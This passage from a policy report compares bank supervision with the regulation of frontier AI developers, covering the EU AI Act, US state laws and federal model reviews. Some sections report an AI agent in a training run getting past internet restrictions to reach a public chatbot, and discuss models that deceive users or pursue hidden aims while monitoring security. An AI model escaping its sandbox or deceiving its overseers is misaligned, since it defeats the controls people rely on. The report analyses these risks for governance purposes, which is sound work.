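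*FSA Review of Northern Rock Supervision*, a response to the published summary by Varma, a finance professor, objects that it is always possible to criticise supervisors with hindsight. That is a fair reply to criticism over the bank's business model, which many people admired at the time, but it doesn't excuse a year without a supervisory meeting.

### Strong finances and poor conduct in Australia

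Northern Rock's weakness was at least financial, the kind prudential supervisors look for. A series of Australian reviews in 2018 and 2019 examined the harm that profitable institutions can do.

In 2017 APRA set up an inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, one of the country's four big banks, after the authorities accused it of breaking money-laundering law. The panel reported in May 2018 that continued financial success had made the bank less alert to other kinds of risk, and that its leaders had been slow to deal with poor compliance and customer complaints. APRA responded by adding A$1 billion to the bank's capital requirement.

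Meanwhile, a royal commission led by Kenneth Hayne was examining misconduct across the industry, including by banks and wealth managers that had charged customers for services they never provided. In his interim report of September 2018, Hayne noted that APRA had never gone to court over misconduct. His final report, in February 2019, recommended regular reviews of the regulators' abilities, beginning with APRA. That July, the panel for the Treasury's capability review found APRA strong on traditional financial risks but slow and tentative with others.

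APRA didn't disclose how it had rated the Commonwealth Bank during those years. A good PAIRS rating might have been correct, because PAIRS estimated the chance that an institution would fail, and the bank remained very profitable and was never close to failing while it harmed its customers. PAIRS would also have averaged a bad governance score with better ones. These limitations make it easier to understand why the SRI Model defines impact more broadly and allows one bad rating to determine the result.

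### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) lent to and took deposits from technology companies in California. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and that evening the bank told regulators to expect another $100 billion of withdrawals the next day. Regulators closed the bank on the morning of March 10.

American supervisors rate banks from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) on a scale called CAMELS, which covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The Federal Reserve has a separate scale for large bank holding companies. In the summer of 2022 its supervisors lowered SVB's management rating to "fair" and rated its governance and controls "deficient", as Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told the Senate in March 2023. Those ratings restricted the company's growth by acquisition. The downgrades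 came only about eight months before SVB failed, and they concerned how the company was run more than the losses already on its books.

*Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, a 2026 article by Tarullo, a Harvard law professor who earlier oversaw bank supervision as a Federal Reserve governor, gives the most probing account of what supervisors missed. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had quadrupled in size in a few years, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry. It had invested much of that money in long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. At the end of 2022 SVB reported equity of $15 billion, but at market prices the figure was about minus $3 billion.

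SVB complied with the capital rules anyway, because they let a bank of its size ignore most of these losses until it sold the bonds. The supervisors seem to have been reassured because the bonds were safe from default, and didn't recognise how much less cash selling them would raise in an emergency. They paid more attention to SVB's procedures for managing liquidity than to how much liquidity it had. Tarullo also finds no sign that they understood the danger of having so many large depositors in one industry.

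SVB's supervisors noticed other problems but didn't press the bank to fix them. When SVB's own models gave worrying results, the bank changed the models' assumptions instead of its behaviour, and the supervisors didn't respond quickly or firmly. In July 2022 the bank failed to meet a new requirement to hold enough liquid assets for 30 days of stress. The supervisors may have accepted its explanation that the shortfall was "operational" rather than real, but either way they took no action. Federal Reserve staff in Washington ran a model that showed a possible liquidity problem, and nobody followed up. In its own April 2023 review, the Federal Reserve counted 31 supervisory findings that were still unresolved when SVB failed, about three times as many as at comparable banks.

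Officials also underestimated the impact SVB's failure would have. It was only the 16th-largest bank in the country, and the main liquidity rule for large banks didn't apply to it until December 2022, when its reliance on short-term funding from financial markets passed a threshold. Yet when SVB and the 29th-largest bank, Signature, failed on the same weekend, the government took extraordinary measures to stop the panic spreading. The Federal Reserve's inspector general found that SVB's supervisors lacked the expertise they needed as the bank grew. An impact rating based on last year's size can quickly become outdated when a company grows this fast.

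### Why officials hold back

Tarullo attributes weak supervision more to how supervisory agencies manage their own staff than to the usual explanation, that officials hope for jobs in the industry. He thinks this happens in some cases but doesn't find it convincing as a general explanation.

Senior officials can't watch everything that frontline supervisors do, so they set priorities, and over time the priorities become a checklist. A supervisor who neglects the list to pursue an unfamiliar danger risks a reprimand, or may ask for permission to act and be refused. If the bank learns of the refusal, it has less reason to listen to the supervisor next time. Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether they worry more about being blamed for a future failure than about ignoring the agency's priorities. They generally replied that a failure is unlikely in any given case, while ignoring the priorities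 would damage their careers immediately. He admits that this was unscientific, but the answers fit APRA's worry about box-ticking.

Outside pressure also mostly favours leniency. A bank knows when a supervisor has been too strict and can complain to the supervisor's superiors or a friendly politician, but outsiders rarely know when a supervisor has been too lenient. In 2006, when American agencies proposed guidance to restrain commercial property lending, members of Congress from both parties objected that it would hurt economic growth. More than 500 banks failed over the next several years, many of them after heavy losses on such loans.

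One remedy is to limit supervisors' discretion. After the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators had let insolvent lenders stay open while losses mounted, Congress required officials to take certain steps as a bank's capital fell. Such rules make delay harder only for dangers that the chosen measure picks up, and SVB's reported capital was well above the minimum.

The Federal Reserve tried another remedy for the eight American banks considered important to the global financial system. It set up committees of the banks' supervisors, economists and market specialists, where staff could raise half-formed concerns informally. Tarullo thinks the committees are better able to spot new risks, though people who had worked in them told him that the arrangement had begun to become rigid. He considers it too expensive to extend to thousands of banks. Expense would matter less with frontier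 AI developers because there are so few.

American regulators have since moved away from judging how well a bank is run. Under a Federal Reserve rule of November 2025, a bank with satisfactory capital and liquidity can count as "well managed" even if its governance and controls are deficient. A proposal described in the OCC's *Supervisory Ratings* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, would likewise focus CAMELS on "material financial risks". SVB's supervisors did spend too much time on process, which supports the case for reform. But if the 2025 rule had been in force in 2022, SVB would probably have kept its "well managed" status, because its deficient rating was for governance. APRA took the opposite approach in response to its own troubles, letting one bad rating decide the result.

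### Institutions that seem too small to matter

Any system that directs more attention to large, risky institutions leaves less for the others. The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin examined this problem in *When Risk-Based Regulation Aims Low* (2012). Even if each small firm poses little danger, many small dangers can add up to a large one, especially if the firms share a weakness. A low rating can also go out of date unnoticed because the regulator has little contact with the firm. Black and Baldwin discuss ways to monitor low-risk firms at modest cost, such as random inspections and campaigns on a single theme.

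In earlier work on risk-based regulation, they also warned that officials may look for the risks their framework already lists and miss new ones. Their warning resembles Tarullo's point about checklists, but it was about regulators in general, including environmental agencies.

Trio Capital, a small Australian superannuation trustee, collapsed in 2009, while PAIRS was in use, after a fraud that cost investors about A$176 million. A parliamentary committee reported in 2012 that APRA had reviewed Trio several times without uncovering the fraud. The loss was tiny compared with the superannuation system, but some investors lost their retirement savings.

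The FSA neglected Northern Rock even though it had classed the bank as high impact. An analyst told Moore that the affair showed the danger of concentrating on the very biggest firms, but it supports that argument less well than people assumed at the time.

### Do ratings add anything to the public accounts?

Researchers assess how well ratings perform in general by comparing the ratings of many banks with what happened to those banks later, because individual disasters can't show this. Anyone can estimate a bank's chance of failure from its published accounts, so the comparison has to test whether ratings predict failure better than those estimates do.

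*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2024) uses data on most American commercial banks from 1865 to 2023. Before a failure, a bank typically had rising losses, shrinking capital and a growing dependence on expensive funding, and simple measures of these from its accounts predicted failures well. In the modern part of the data, according to the paper's 2025 update, a measure of insolvency alone provided most of the accounts' predictive power.

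Examiners' ratings can compete with public data as predictors of bank failure if the ratings are recent. Cole and Gunther (1995) tested how well examiners' ratings and a statistical model using only public accounting data distinguished banks that would fail from banks that would survive. The model was usually more accurate once a bank had gone more than two quarters without an examination. The result comes from American banks several decades ago, and predicting failure isn't the rating's main purpose. Even so, if a rating loses its advantage after six months, the three years that the FSA allowed between major reviews of Northern Rock are hard to defend.

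Other studies find that ratings contain useful information about future trouble:

| Study | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| *The contribution of on-site examination ratings to an empirical model of bank failures* | A statistical model of how long American banks survive | Overall ratings and ratings of specific components help explain failure |
| Gaul and Jones (2021) | CAMELS ratings from 1984 to 2020 | Overall and management ratings predict later performance and risk |
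| Columbia SIPA/Bank Policy Institute's *Supervision Matters* (2026), summarising work by Beyhaghi and colleagues | Ratings of American bank holding companies | Ratings reflect public data, but examiners add information that isn't public |

In the survival study, a downgrade raised the chance of failure more if the bank's rating was already weak. This pattern resembles the steep curve of APRA's PAIRS probability index, though it doesn't confirm the fourth power used in the index.

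Gaul and Jones's finding that management ratings have predictive value is also important, because management is the hardest CAMELS component to calculate from accounts. It suggests that officials' opinions about managers are not mostly noise. But Tarullo quotes Beyhaghi and colleagues' finding that examiners become stricter after periods of stress and more permissive when the economy is expanding, which is when banks tend to take the risks that later ruin them.

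The most favourable evidence comes from *Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025), which found that supervisors anticipate most bank failures with a high degree of accuracy. In a revised version, Correia and colleagues explain that a bank usually fails because supervisors decide to close it after its accounts show too little capital. Supervisors also influence those accounts by making troubled banks admit to losses. The officials who gave a bank a terrible rating before it failed therefore had some control over whether their prediction came true. Their influence also makes it harder to compare ratings with public data, since part of that data exists because supervisors insisted on it.

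### The failures that didn't happen

Suppose supervisors give 100 banks a poor rating and ten of them fail. The other 90 may have been safe all along, which would make most of the ratings false alarms, or the ratings may have worked because supervisors forced those banks to fix their problems. The number of failures would be the same either way.

Official inquiries reveal more about supervisors' failures than their successes. In the United States, an inspector general must investigate a bank failure that causes a serious loss to the deposit insurance fund, but nobody has to report on a bank that recovered. Tarullo also cautions readers of the inquiries into SVB and other failed banks that a difficult but reasonable decision looks foolish in hindsight, and that investigators choose which facts to publish, perhaps sometimes to protect colleagues.

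APRA's record is also hard to interpret. No large Australian bank failed while APRA used PAIRS, even during the 2008 financial crisis. But the government guaranteed bank deposits and much of the banks' borrowing in October 2008, and the country avoided a deep recession. PAIRS may have helped too, but the absence of failures doesn't show how much.

Researchers have partly solved the problem by finding banks that received more or less supervision for reasons unrelated to their condition. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser, uses the fact that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district get more attention. It compares them with similar banks that rank lower because their districts contain bigger ones. The more heavily supervised banks had less risky loans and suffered less in downturns, but didn't grow more slowly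 or earn less.

Correia and colleagues compared stricter and more lenient supervisors during the 2008 crisis. Stricter supervisors made banks recognise more losses and closed failing banks sooner, which reduced the cost to the deposit insurance fund. But strictness could also reduce lending.

These studies are the best evidence that supervision prevents harm, but they test the effects of supervisors' attention and strictness. None compares supervisors who use a formal rating with equally capable supervisors who don't. The case for ratings is therefore indirect. Attention helps, and a recent rating gives officials a reasonable idea of which banks need it. A good rating deserves much less trust when an institution is growing quickly, has an unusual business and hasn't had a thorough examination lately. All three were true of Northern Rock in 2006 and would be true of any frontier developer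 today.

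## Which risks of general-purpose AI do use-based tiers leave unclassified?

The best-known use tiers are in the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, the same two factors APRA starts from. But a system's class depends mostly on which of the Act's lists, if any, includes its purpose, and nobody estimates probability or severity for the individual system.

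| Use tier | What places a system in it | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A listed practice, such as scoring people on their social behaviour or, in most cases, inferring employees' emotions at work | Nobody may sell or use the system for this in the EU |
| High-risk | A safety role in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or a listed purpose in one of eight areas, including hiring, education, credit and border control | The supplier must manage risks, test the system, document it and make human oversight possible; users have some duties too |
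| Transparency | Talking to people, or generating artificial text, sound or images | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI or its output |
| Everything else | No listed purpose | Almost no duties under the Act |

A system's classification depends in large part on the purpose its supplier gives. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, explains that a component performs a "safety function" if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A component intended only for convenience or efficiency doesn't, even if it is part of the same product. In the eight sensitive areas, a system that only does a narrow task, such as sorting incoming documents, can also avoid the high-risk class if it poses no significant danger and doesn't build profiles of people.

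In PAIRS terms, a use tier is closest to a gross risk score, because it leaves out a company's own controls. It also leaves out scale, so hiring software with ten customers is in the same tier as hiring software with ten thousand. That is defensible, since the tier only determines which duties a supplier owes. But if an official had time to visit only one of the two suppliers, the tier would not help them choose.

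The Act's newest prohibition, in effect since December 2, 2026, covers AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies even if the supplier never intended such output, as long as the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the supplier has no reasonable safeguards against it. Whether a general image generator is legal therefore depends partly on how well the company controls it, so this rule comes closer to addressing net risk. Legislators could write it this way because they already knew which harm they wanted to prevent.

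A general-purpose model fits poorly into any of these lists, because its developer hasn't chosen one purpose for it. If an employer adapts a general assistant to rank job applicants, the employer normally takes on the duties of a high-risk supplier, so someone is responsible for that use. But the lists have no class for what the model could do before anyone has picked a use. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate category for such models. Legislators added one during the negotiations, after systems like ChatGPT made the omission hard to ignore.

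### The EU's category for the most capable models

Every developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though the terms are lighter for some open models. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that come from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through products built on the model.

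The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in California's laws. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and it can change the threshold without new legislation. Its criteria for designation include the model's abilities and its number of users. If at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to a model, the Act presumes it has a high impact on the market. Like some of APRA's impact indicators, this measures who depends on the model, but it applies to one model and not to the company behind it.

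The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

These duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet them. Companies that sign the safety chapter agree to examine four dangers in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model. By the time they release a model, they must send a report on its risks to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused.

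A company that refuses to sign a code of practice must still meet its duties under the Act, but it has to demonstrate compliance in some other way. In the recitals to the July amendment, the European Union describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and notes that signing one gives a company no presumption of conformity. The amendment also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding legal act.

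#### What officials can do since August 2026

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on models, and it does so through the AI Office. The July amendment did not change the articles on designation, developers' duties or the Commission's powers over models. Officials can demand documents, evaluate a model through its interface or its source code, and require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

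The law firm Cooley notes that the duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and that the AI Office's enforcement powers kept their original start date of August 2, 2026. But the amendment postponed most duties for high-risk uses, to December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and August 2028 for regulated products. For the next year, the rules for general-purpose models, which legislators added late, will therefore have more effect than the high-risk rules at the centre of the original design.

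The amendment also gave the AI Office new powers, which Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, dates to August 2. These powers look much more like a bank supervisor's. The AI Office can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff, seal its rooms and impose daily penalties if the company still won't cooperate. It must publish its decisions on breaches and name the companies, whereas APRA does not publish its ratings.

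The new powers have two limits. First, they cover AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, such as a chatbot, but not the model itself. An official who inspects a chatbot will presumably still learn something about the underlying model, and can use that information to enforce the rest of the Act. Second, the AI Office can enter only premises in the EU, while the leading developers do most of their research elsewhere.

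Even so, the systemic-risk category closes the most obvious gap in the use tiers. A developer must check whether its model can help someone make a biological weapon, and address the risk if it can, even though no customer will declare weapon-making as the intended purpose.

### How much of the Carnegie critique survives?

Ball and Ramakrishnan name several dangers that they think use-based rules can't cover. Some of their examples are mainly objections to model-based rules, but they count at least as strongly against use tiers. The EU category addresses some of these dangers better than others.

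#### Dangers that arise in training

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a model that learns during training to deceive people may deceive its own users. Requiring more paperwork from users would make little sense as a response to a model that blackmails or defrauds them.

Here the EU category answers the objection fairly well, because the developer has to do the testing and signatories of the code must consider loss of control. The remaining difficulty is technical, since a legal duty to evaluate a model can be no more effective than the available tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on tasks for long periods. When OpenAI's staff began to use it on a limited scale, they saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and the company paused access.

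Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and the other is a much weaker model that has it. Together they could be more dangerous than either is alone. A thorough assessment of the agent would cover the other models it can reach, but the weaker model may fall below the threshold and never get a systemic-risk assessment of its own.

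#### Stolen methods and hostile insiders

The Act only partly covers the theft of an algorithmic secret, such as a much more efficient way to train models. It requires protection of the model and its infrastructure, and one of its recitals, which guide interpretation but don't create duties, mentions securing algorithms as a way to do this. Read this way, the duty would cover a training method whose theft exposed a model already on sale. It less clearly covers a promising method that exists only in a research team's notes. Moreover, the harm that worries Ball and Ramakrishnan would come from a different model, which the thief builds with the stolen method.

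They are also concerned about an employee who sabotages the company's internal safety systems, or who secretly takes over the process for detecting worrying behaviour in models. The code of practice asks signatories to name the attackers their security should withstand, and these must include insiders. This covers theft of a model by an employee reasonably well. Sabotage of the safety process is harder to fit under a cybersecurity duty, though the code's risk management requirements would help.

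#### Safety procedures that a company abandons

A developer might also abolish an internal safeguard without telling anyone. Signatories of the code promise to assign people responsibility for systemic risk at each level of the organisation, give them enough resources, and send the AI Office any update to their risk framework within five business days. A signatory that secretly dissolved its safety committee would probably break at least one of these promises.

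The Act itself does not specifically require companies to maintain such a committee, so a lot depends on the voluntary code. Officials would also have to find out if a committee had stopped meeting. The AI Office can demand documents, but these may still describe the committee as active, and an official would learn more by attending a meeting. APRA's supervisors deal directly with the board of an institution that worries them, which gives them a better chance of noticing that a documented safeguard is not in use.

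#### Models that stay inside the company

The largest gap is internal deployment, a developer's use of a model in its own work, including before any public release. According to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act applies to companies that place an AI system on the EU market or put it into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing them on the market. A recital also excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer that kept its strongest model for its own research might therefore owe no systemic-risk duties for it.

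The law is less clear about a model that staff use for months before its release. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but its duty to assess systemic risk expressly includes risks from development. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission interpreted the duties as covering a model's whole life, starting with its main training run. The code also calls for a description of any use of the model to develop or oversee other models.

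At least one developer sees the law as covering only part of its internal work. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with EU and California rules, and the framework covers the models the company deploys externally and, in some cases, internal ones. Its separate Preparedness Framework describes its own approach to severe risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

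Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that use-based rules could cover some internal deployment. A trading rule, for example, could apply to a developer that used its model to trade on financial markets, as it would to any other trader. They are more worried about a model with hidden bad aims that a company uses to train successor models or monitor its own security, because that model could compromise many others. Rules on hiring or credit don't cover this activity, and the EU category may not either if the company never sells the first model.

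### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. The company wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks ended.

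On September 20, an AI agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company stopped that run and later halted all other training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models. OpenAI acknowledged that its safety argument had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would catch any successful attempt. Training resumed on October 1. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that the suspension lasted 11 days.

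No use tier could have classified this event, because the agent had no customer and no intended purpose in the legal sense, and the company was still training the model. On the Commission's reading of the Act, a developer that meant to sell such a model in the EU would already owe systemic-risk duties for it. But the duty to report incidents mainly covers grave outcomes, such as deaths or the disruption of critical infrastructure, so a visit to a chatbot probably wouldn't count.

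A prudential supervisor would still want to hear about the incident. The visible harm was small, but a control the developer had relied on didn't work. This is evidence about the developer's net risk and bears on every model it trains behind the same restrictions. Under PAIRS, a supervisor who learned of an equivalent weakness at a bank could have raised the bank's operational risk score without waiting for customers to lose money.

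You could also read the episode as a success for voluntary caution. OpenAI found the fault, stopped work and published an account. On September 28 it showed similar restraint by delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

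OpenAI set the standard and also decided when training was safe to resume. Outsiders know about this incident through the company's own report, so they can't tell how many similar incidents other developers have had.

OpenAI has since tightened its procedures. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, as described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model also needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The first review comes at a stage that use-based tiers don't cover. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. That would attach a duty to the training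 itself, well before there is a product to classify.

### Australia's attempt to classify general-purpose models

Australia, the country that produced PAIRS, has considered the same problem but so far has no equivalent of the EU category. In June 2023 its industry department published a discussion paper, *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia*, outlining a possible scheme that would classify AI applications as low, medium or high risk. For example, a spam filter would be low risk and a surgical robot high risk.

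The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, thought the scheme's three broad levels were too crude to match controls to the particular dangers of each application. It also said the scheme neither acknowledged nor addressed new risks to public safety from the most capable models. The institute wanted existing regulators to handle applications under existing law, updated where necessary. For frontier models, it recommended international standards and a government body with technical expertise. That body would help the other regulators and might write and enforce rules for developers.

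The government partly accepted the second objection. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI, including testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The guardrails would have applied to AI with certain foreseeable high-risk uses and, separately, to advanced general-purpose models, on the grounds that nobody can predict all their uses. The government was admitting that a list of uses wasn't enough. Its proposal would also have put all these general-purpose models in one class, whatever their developers' size or competence.

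In December 2025 the government published a national AI plan and decided to rely on existing laws and regulators, with technical advice from a new AI Safety Institute, rather than legislate the guardrails. In July 2026 it announced an Office of AI to coordinate policy. These arrangements resemble the first half of what the Gradient Institute wanted, since sector regulators deal with applications and can get expert help. It also wanted a body that could make and enforce rules for frontier developers, which still doesn't exist. APRA can ask a bank how it manages the AI it buys, but it has no authority over an American developer just because an Australian bank depends on the developer's model.

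### Why context still matters

The Gradient Institute's advice on applications also contains the best argument for paying attention to uses, which is that many harms depend on where a system is used. The same model can summarise a novel or help decide who gets a disability payment, and a mistake that is trivial in the first case can cause someone serious hardship in the second. The business or agency that uses the model chooses the task, supplies the data, handles appeals and decides whether a person checks the result, and the developer may know none of this.

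Harm from automated systems doesn't require a frontier model. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system to select childcare benefit claims for closer checks, and for several years one of its inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The wider scandal over false fraud accusations, in which officials made thousands of families repay large sums, brought down the government in January 2021. The software was far below any compute threshold that regulators now use, and a rating of frontier developers would not have included its developer. The EU's list of high-risk uses covers this kind of system because it includes the assessment of public benefits.

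Ball and Ramakrishnan accept part of this argument. They think risk plans and impact assessments could be reasonable for a bank or insurer that uses AI to decide on loans or health claims. But they object that such rules are too broad and would require legislators to foresee the dangerous uses of a general-purpose technology. A long list of regulated uses could also discourage the small experiments through which businesses discover what the technology is good for.

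An employer can add a human reviewer to an AI hiring tool or stop using it, but it can't retrain the underlying model, inspect the developer's security or learn why a training run stopped. A use-based tier puts the duty on the right party when harm comes from the employer's choices, but the most an employer can do about harm that originates inside the developer is switch suppliers, and it has little information for choosing a better one.

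## Which laws already single out AI developers, and do they grade them?

Three American states have passed laws that regulate frontier developers directly, regardless of how customers use the models. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. New York passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December and amended it early in 2026 to match California's law more closely. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026. Members of Congress are promoting three competing bills, and the Trump administration has begun reviewing some models before their release.

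A law that singles out AI developers can treat all those it covers alike, or it can scrutinize some more closely, as APRA does with banks, because their failure would do more harm or because they manage their risks badly. The state laws use a company's revenue as a rough measure of its importance, and one of the federal bills does so in more detail. No law now in force rates how well a developer manages risk.

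### One revenue line in three states

All three states define a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. If its annual revenue also exceeds $500 million, it is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* confirms the revenue figure for the newest of the three laws.

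Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model at release. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property in one incident. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, so California covers part of the internal deployment that the EU's systemic-risk category may miss.

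New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the same two thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office to oversee AI developers inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The Act doesn't set up a rating for developers.

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the three laws as otherwise very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the state's disclosure and whistleblower rules start in January 2027, but large developers don't need a framework or an audit until January 2028.

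Law firms disagree about whether the three laws amount to a national system. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks they have become a de facto national standard, since a developer is unlikely to build one version of a model for Illinois and another for Ohio. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. For developers of frontier models, Davis Wright Tremaine's view seems closer, because the thresholds match and a company that satisfies the strictest state's law will satisfy most of what the others require.

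The $500 million revenue line is a very rough measure of impact. A company with high revenue probably has many customers who would suffer if its models failed, and it can afford lawyers and safety staff. But the line sorts developers into only two groups, so a company that earns $600 million has the same duties as one that earns $60 billion. A developer with little revenue may also be dangerous. A well-funded laboratory could train a very capable model, use it only for its own research and sell nothing. Unless it has a high-revenue affiliate, it would stay below the line and would not have to produce the framework or the summaries of internal risk.

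The Illinois audit mainly checks compliance rather than quality. A developer that promises in its framework to test its security every month, but misses two months, would get a worse audit than one that promises a single yearly test and does it, even though the first has the better security programme. An auditor's report might still contain a good deal that a supervisor could use, but the law doesn't make supervision lighter or heavier depending on what the auditor finds.

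California may soon change its law. The state's governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, plans to work with legislators from January on recommendations that include emergency shutdown orders and independent monitors, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an edition of the newsletter Transformer.

### Federal reviews with undisclosed terms

The executive branch has acted faster than Congress, and with less explanation. Bullock recounts in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that Trump administration officials dismissed worries about AI and national security for months, until Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. In early June the president signed an executive order that asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan note in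 Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that participation is voluntary.

On June 12, however, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models under export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) concludes that the result is a licensing system in practice, regardless of the order's wording.

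These reviews are closer to bank supervision than the state laws are, in that officials deal with one company at a time, can act before a release and don't have to treat every company the same. But APRA publishes its method and keeps only the individual ratings secret. The administration was still refusing in early November to release information on its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much weight officials gave to the abilities of Anthropic's models, the company's safeguards or something else. Developers can't tell either, unless officials explain it privately, so the reviews give them only a weak incentive to improve any particular safeguard.

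In October the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton (Hashim and Irwin, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the force has now given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, which is a year before the Illinois requirement. No federal statute requires such an audit, so the deadline presumably depends on the same mixture of cooperation and pressure as the reviews. If auditors examine how well a developer's safeguards work, rather than whether its documents are in order, they could give the government much of the information it would need to rate the developer.

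### The FRONTIER Act's three sizes

Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, called it the best federal framework anyone had proposed but thought this clause made it harmful on balance.

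Seven weeks later, on July 23, the two introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a collection of reactions in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. The same release describes the bill as a "tiered, risk-based" framework, but the classes depend on size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out, and each class also has the duties of the classes above it in this table:

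| Class in the July bill | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; have an annual compliance audit; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
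| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed outside verifier for continuing assessment |

The bill counts affiliates' money over the previous 36 months. Its spending test is close to the trigger that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed, although they suggested $1 billion in a single year, with no revenue condition. Because the bill has such a condition, a laboratory that had spent $12 billion in three years but sold only $40 million of services would stay in the lowest class. The bill's sponsors probably wanted to spare young companies, but the same rule would favour a developer that keeps its strongest model for internal use.

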